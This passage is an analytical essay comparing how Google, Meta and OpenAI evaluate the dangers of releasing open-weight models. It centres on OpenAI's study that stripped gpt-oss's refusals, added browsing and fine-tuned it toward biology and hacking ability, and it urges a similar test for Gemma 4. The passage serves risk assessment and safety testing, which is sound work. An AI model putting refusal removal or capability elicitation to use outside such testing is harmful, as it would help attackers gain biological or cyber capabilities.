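They suggest two reasons for the difference between the subjects. First, the original gpt-oss never refused the hacking tests, so there were no refusals to remove, and a browser was rarely useful. Second, most of its failures were general ones, such as managing time badly or giving up on a good approach too soon. It had already been trained heavily in these general skills, so a little more training made little difference.

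OpenAI had also filtered hazardous biological knowledge out of gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved the amount of some biology data. This seems to have achieved little, since gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability that was trained on twice as much of that data. The result suggests that Google would gain little by merely reducing the amount of hazardous text in Gemma's training data. It does not contradict O'Brien and colleagues, who removed nearly all the text on the dangerous subject.

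### How convincing is OpenAI's test?

OpenAI's test of gpt-oss is better evidence than any refusal test, but "worst-case" is too strong a name for it. The researchers had limited data and gave the model fairly simple tools. They did not train it on the documents that OpenAI had filtered out, which an attacker might do. An attacker who downloaded gpt-oss in 2025 can also wait for better training methods than OpenAI had when it made its decision.

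OpenAI retrained gpt-oss for the comparison but not the rival open-weight models, which might also have improved with retraining. The added risk from gpt-oss could therefore be even smaller than it appears from the scores.

The comparison with o3 depends on OpenAI's own judgement that o3 was below High, and OpenAI wanted to release gpt-oss. SecureBio's tests and the outside reviewers only partly address this problem. Wallace and colleagues do not derive a release rule from their results. They say the results contributed to OpenAI's decision, which also considered threat scenarios and safeguards.

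OpenAI gave marginal risk more weight for gpt-oss than for its earlier releases because it could do little about misuse once the weights were public. It would be at least as reasonable to give marginal risk less weight, since a company that cannot correct a mistake has more reason to ask how dangerous the model is in itself. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem and share Williams and colleagues' worry that small increases in risk can add up.

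### The three companies side by side

| | Google | Meta | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis for comparison | Framework 3.1 and the Gemma 4 report | Version 2 and the release of Glimmer | The gpt-oss study |
| Special treatment of open weights | May set aside the recommended security if benefits outweigh risks | Extra training and tougher tests of safeguards for frontier models | More weight on marginal risk |
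| Severe risks covered | CBRN, cyber, manipulation, AI research and misalignment | Chemical and biological, cyber, loss of control | Biology and cyber tested; self-improvement judged far below High |
| Training the model to be dangerous | Not promised, and no published test | Promised for frontier models | Done and published |
| When a release is ruled out | At a CCL, if the remaining risk is unacceptable | At the high level, unless mitigations reduce the risk to moderate | No fixed score in the study |
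| Use of other companies' models | Can make the remaining risk acceptable | Provide context for the assessment | Tested alongside gpt-oss to estimate marginal risk |
| Published about the latest model compared here | General statements about safety tests | A risk rating in each of three areas | Scores before and after harmful training |

Google's framework is the broadest of the three. Meta leaves nuclear and radiological weapons for further research because it thinks the main obstacle for an attacker is getting the materials. Google covers these weapons as well as manipulation, which neither Meta's framework nor OpenAI's study includes. If a Gemma model reached a CCL, Google would have to write a safety case before releasing it, whereas Meta mentions safety cases only for loss of control.

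Google has also kept a larger capability gap between its open and hosted models than OpenAI did. On general benchmarks, gpt-oss matched o4-mini, which OpenAI had introduced earlier the same year. Gemma 4 31B was about a year behind Gemini. OpenAI therefore had more need to test its open model thoroughly, because it could not rely as easily on tests of much stronger hosted models.

But these strengths help only if Google applies its framework to Gemma, and it has not said whether it did so for Gemma 4. Meta's short statement about Glimmer and OpenAI's study are more useful to the public than a broad framework that may not apply to Gemma 4.

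Google's marginal-risk argument is also weaker than OpenAI's, because the Gemma Team only pointed to larger open models. OpenAI ran the same biology tests on gpt-oss and competing models, so readers can see where gpt-oss was ahead and by how much.

### Would the test be worth running on Gemma 4 31B?

Yes, although Google could start with a cheaper version. The main argument against it is that similar models are already public. Artificial Analysis scored Qwen3.6 27B at 38 on the index where Glimmer got 35, and Meta chose both Qwen3.6 27B and Gemma 4 31B as comparisons for Glimmer. All three have about 30 billion parameters, so someone whose computer can run Gemma can probably run the others. Google can therefore argue more easily that Gemma adds little risk than when it could point only to much larger models.

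However, the index measures general ability and does not show which of the three would help an attacker most. Glimmer also came out four months after Gemma 4, so Google could not have used it to justify the release.

Google cannot recall Gemma 4's weights, but it could still test a retrained version now to learn whether its tests of hosted models are a good guide to what people can make from Gemma. Google's results for Gemini suggest that Gemma 4 is below the alert threshold for CBRN, but a Gemma model with special training and a web browser might do much better than the one Google released. If the retrained model were also far below the threshold, Google would have a much stronger case for running fewer tests on the next generation.

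In the gpt-oss results, most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and from browsing. This suggests Google could begin by making a version of Gemma 4 that does not refuse, giving it a browser and running the tests Google already uses for Gemini. Google would need the more expensive specialist training only if the model came close to a threshold.

Google could first run its current hacking tests on Gemma 4 as released, because Gemma 4 roughly matches Gemini 2.5 Pro in general ability, and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyber attacks. Special training added little to gpt-oss's hacking ability, but gpt-oss had already been trained extensively on long tasks. If Gemma 4 had less of that training, an attacker might be able to improve it more.

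Google could also avoid the main flaw in OpenAI's comparison by retraining Qwen3.6 27B in the same way. It would learn how much Gemma adds to what an attacker could make from a similar public model. The best time to do all this is before the next Gemma release, when a bad result could still stop Google from publishing the weights.
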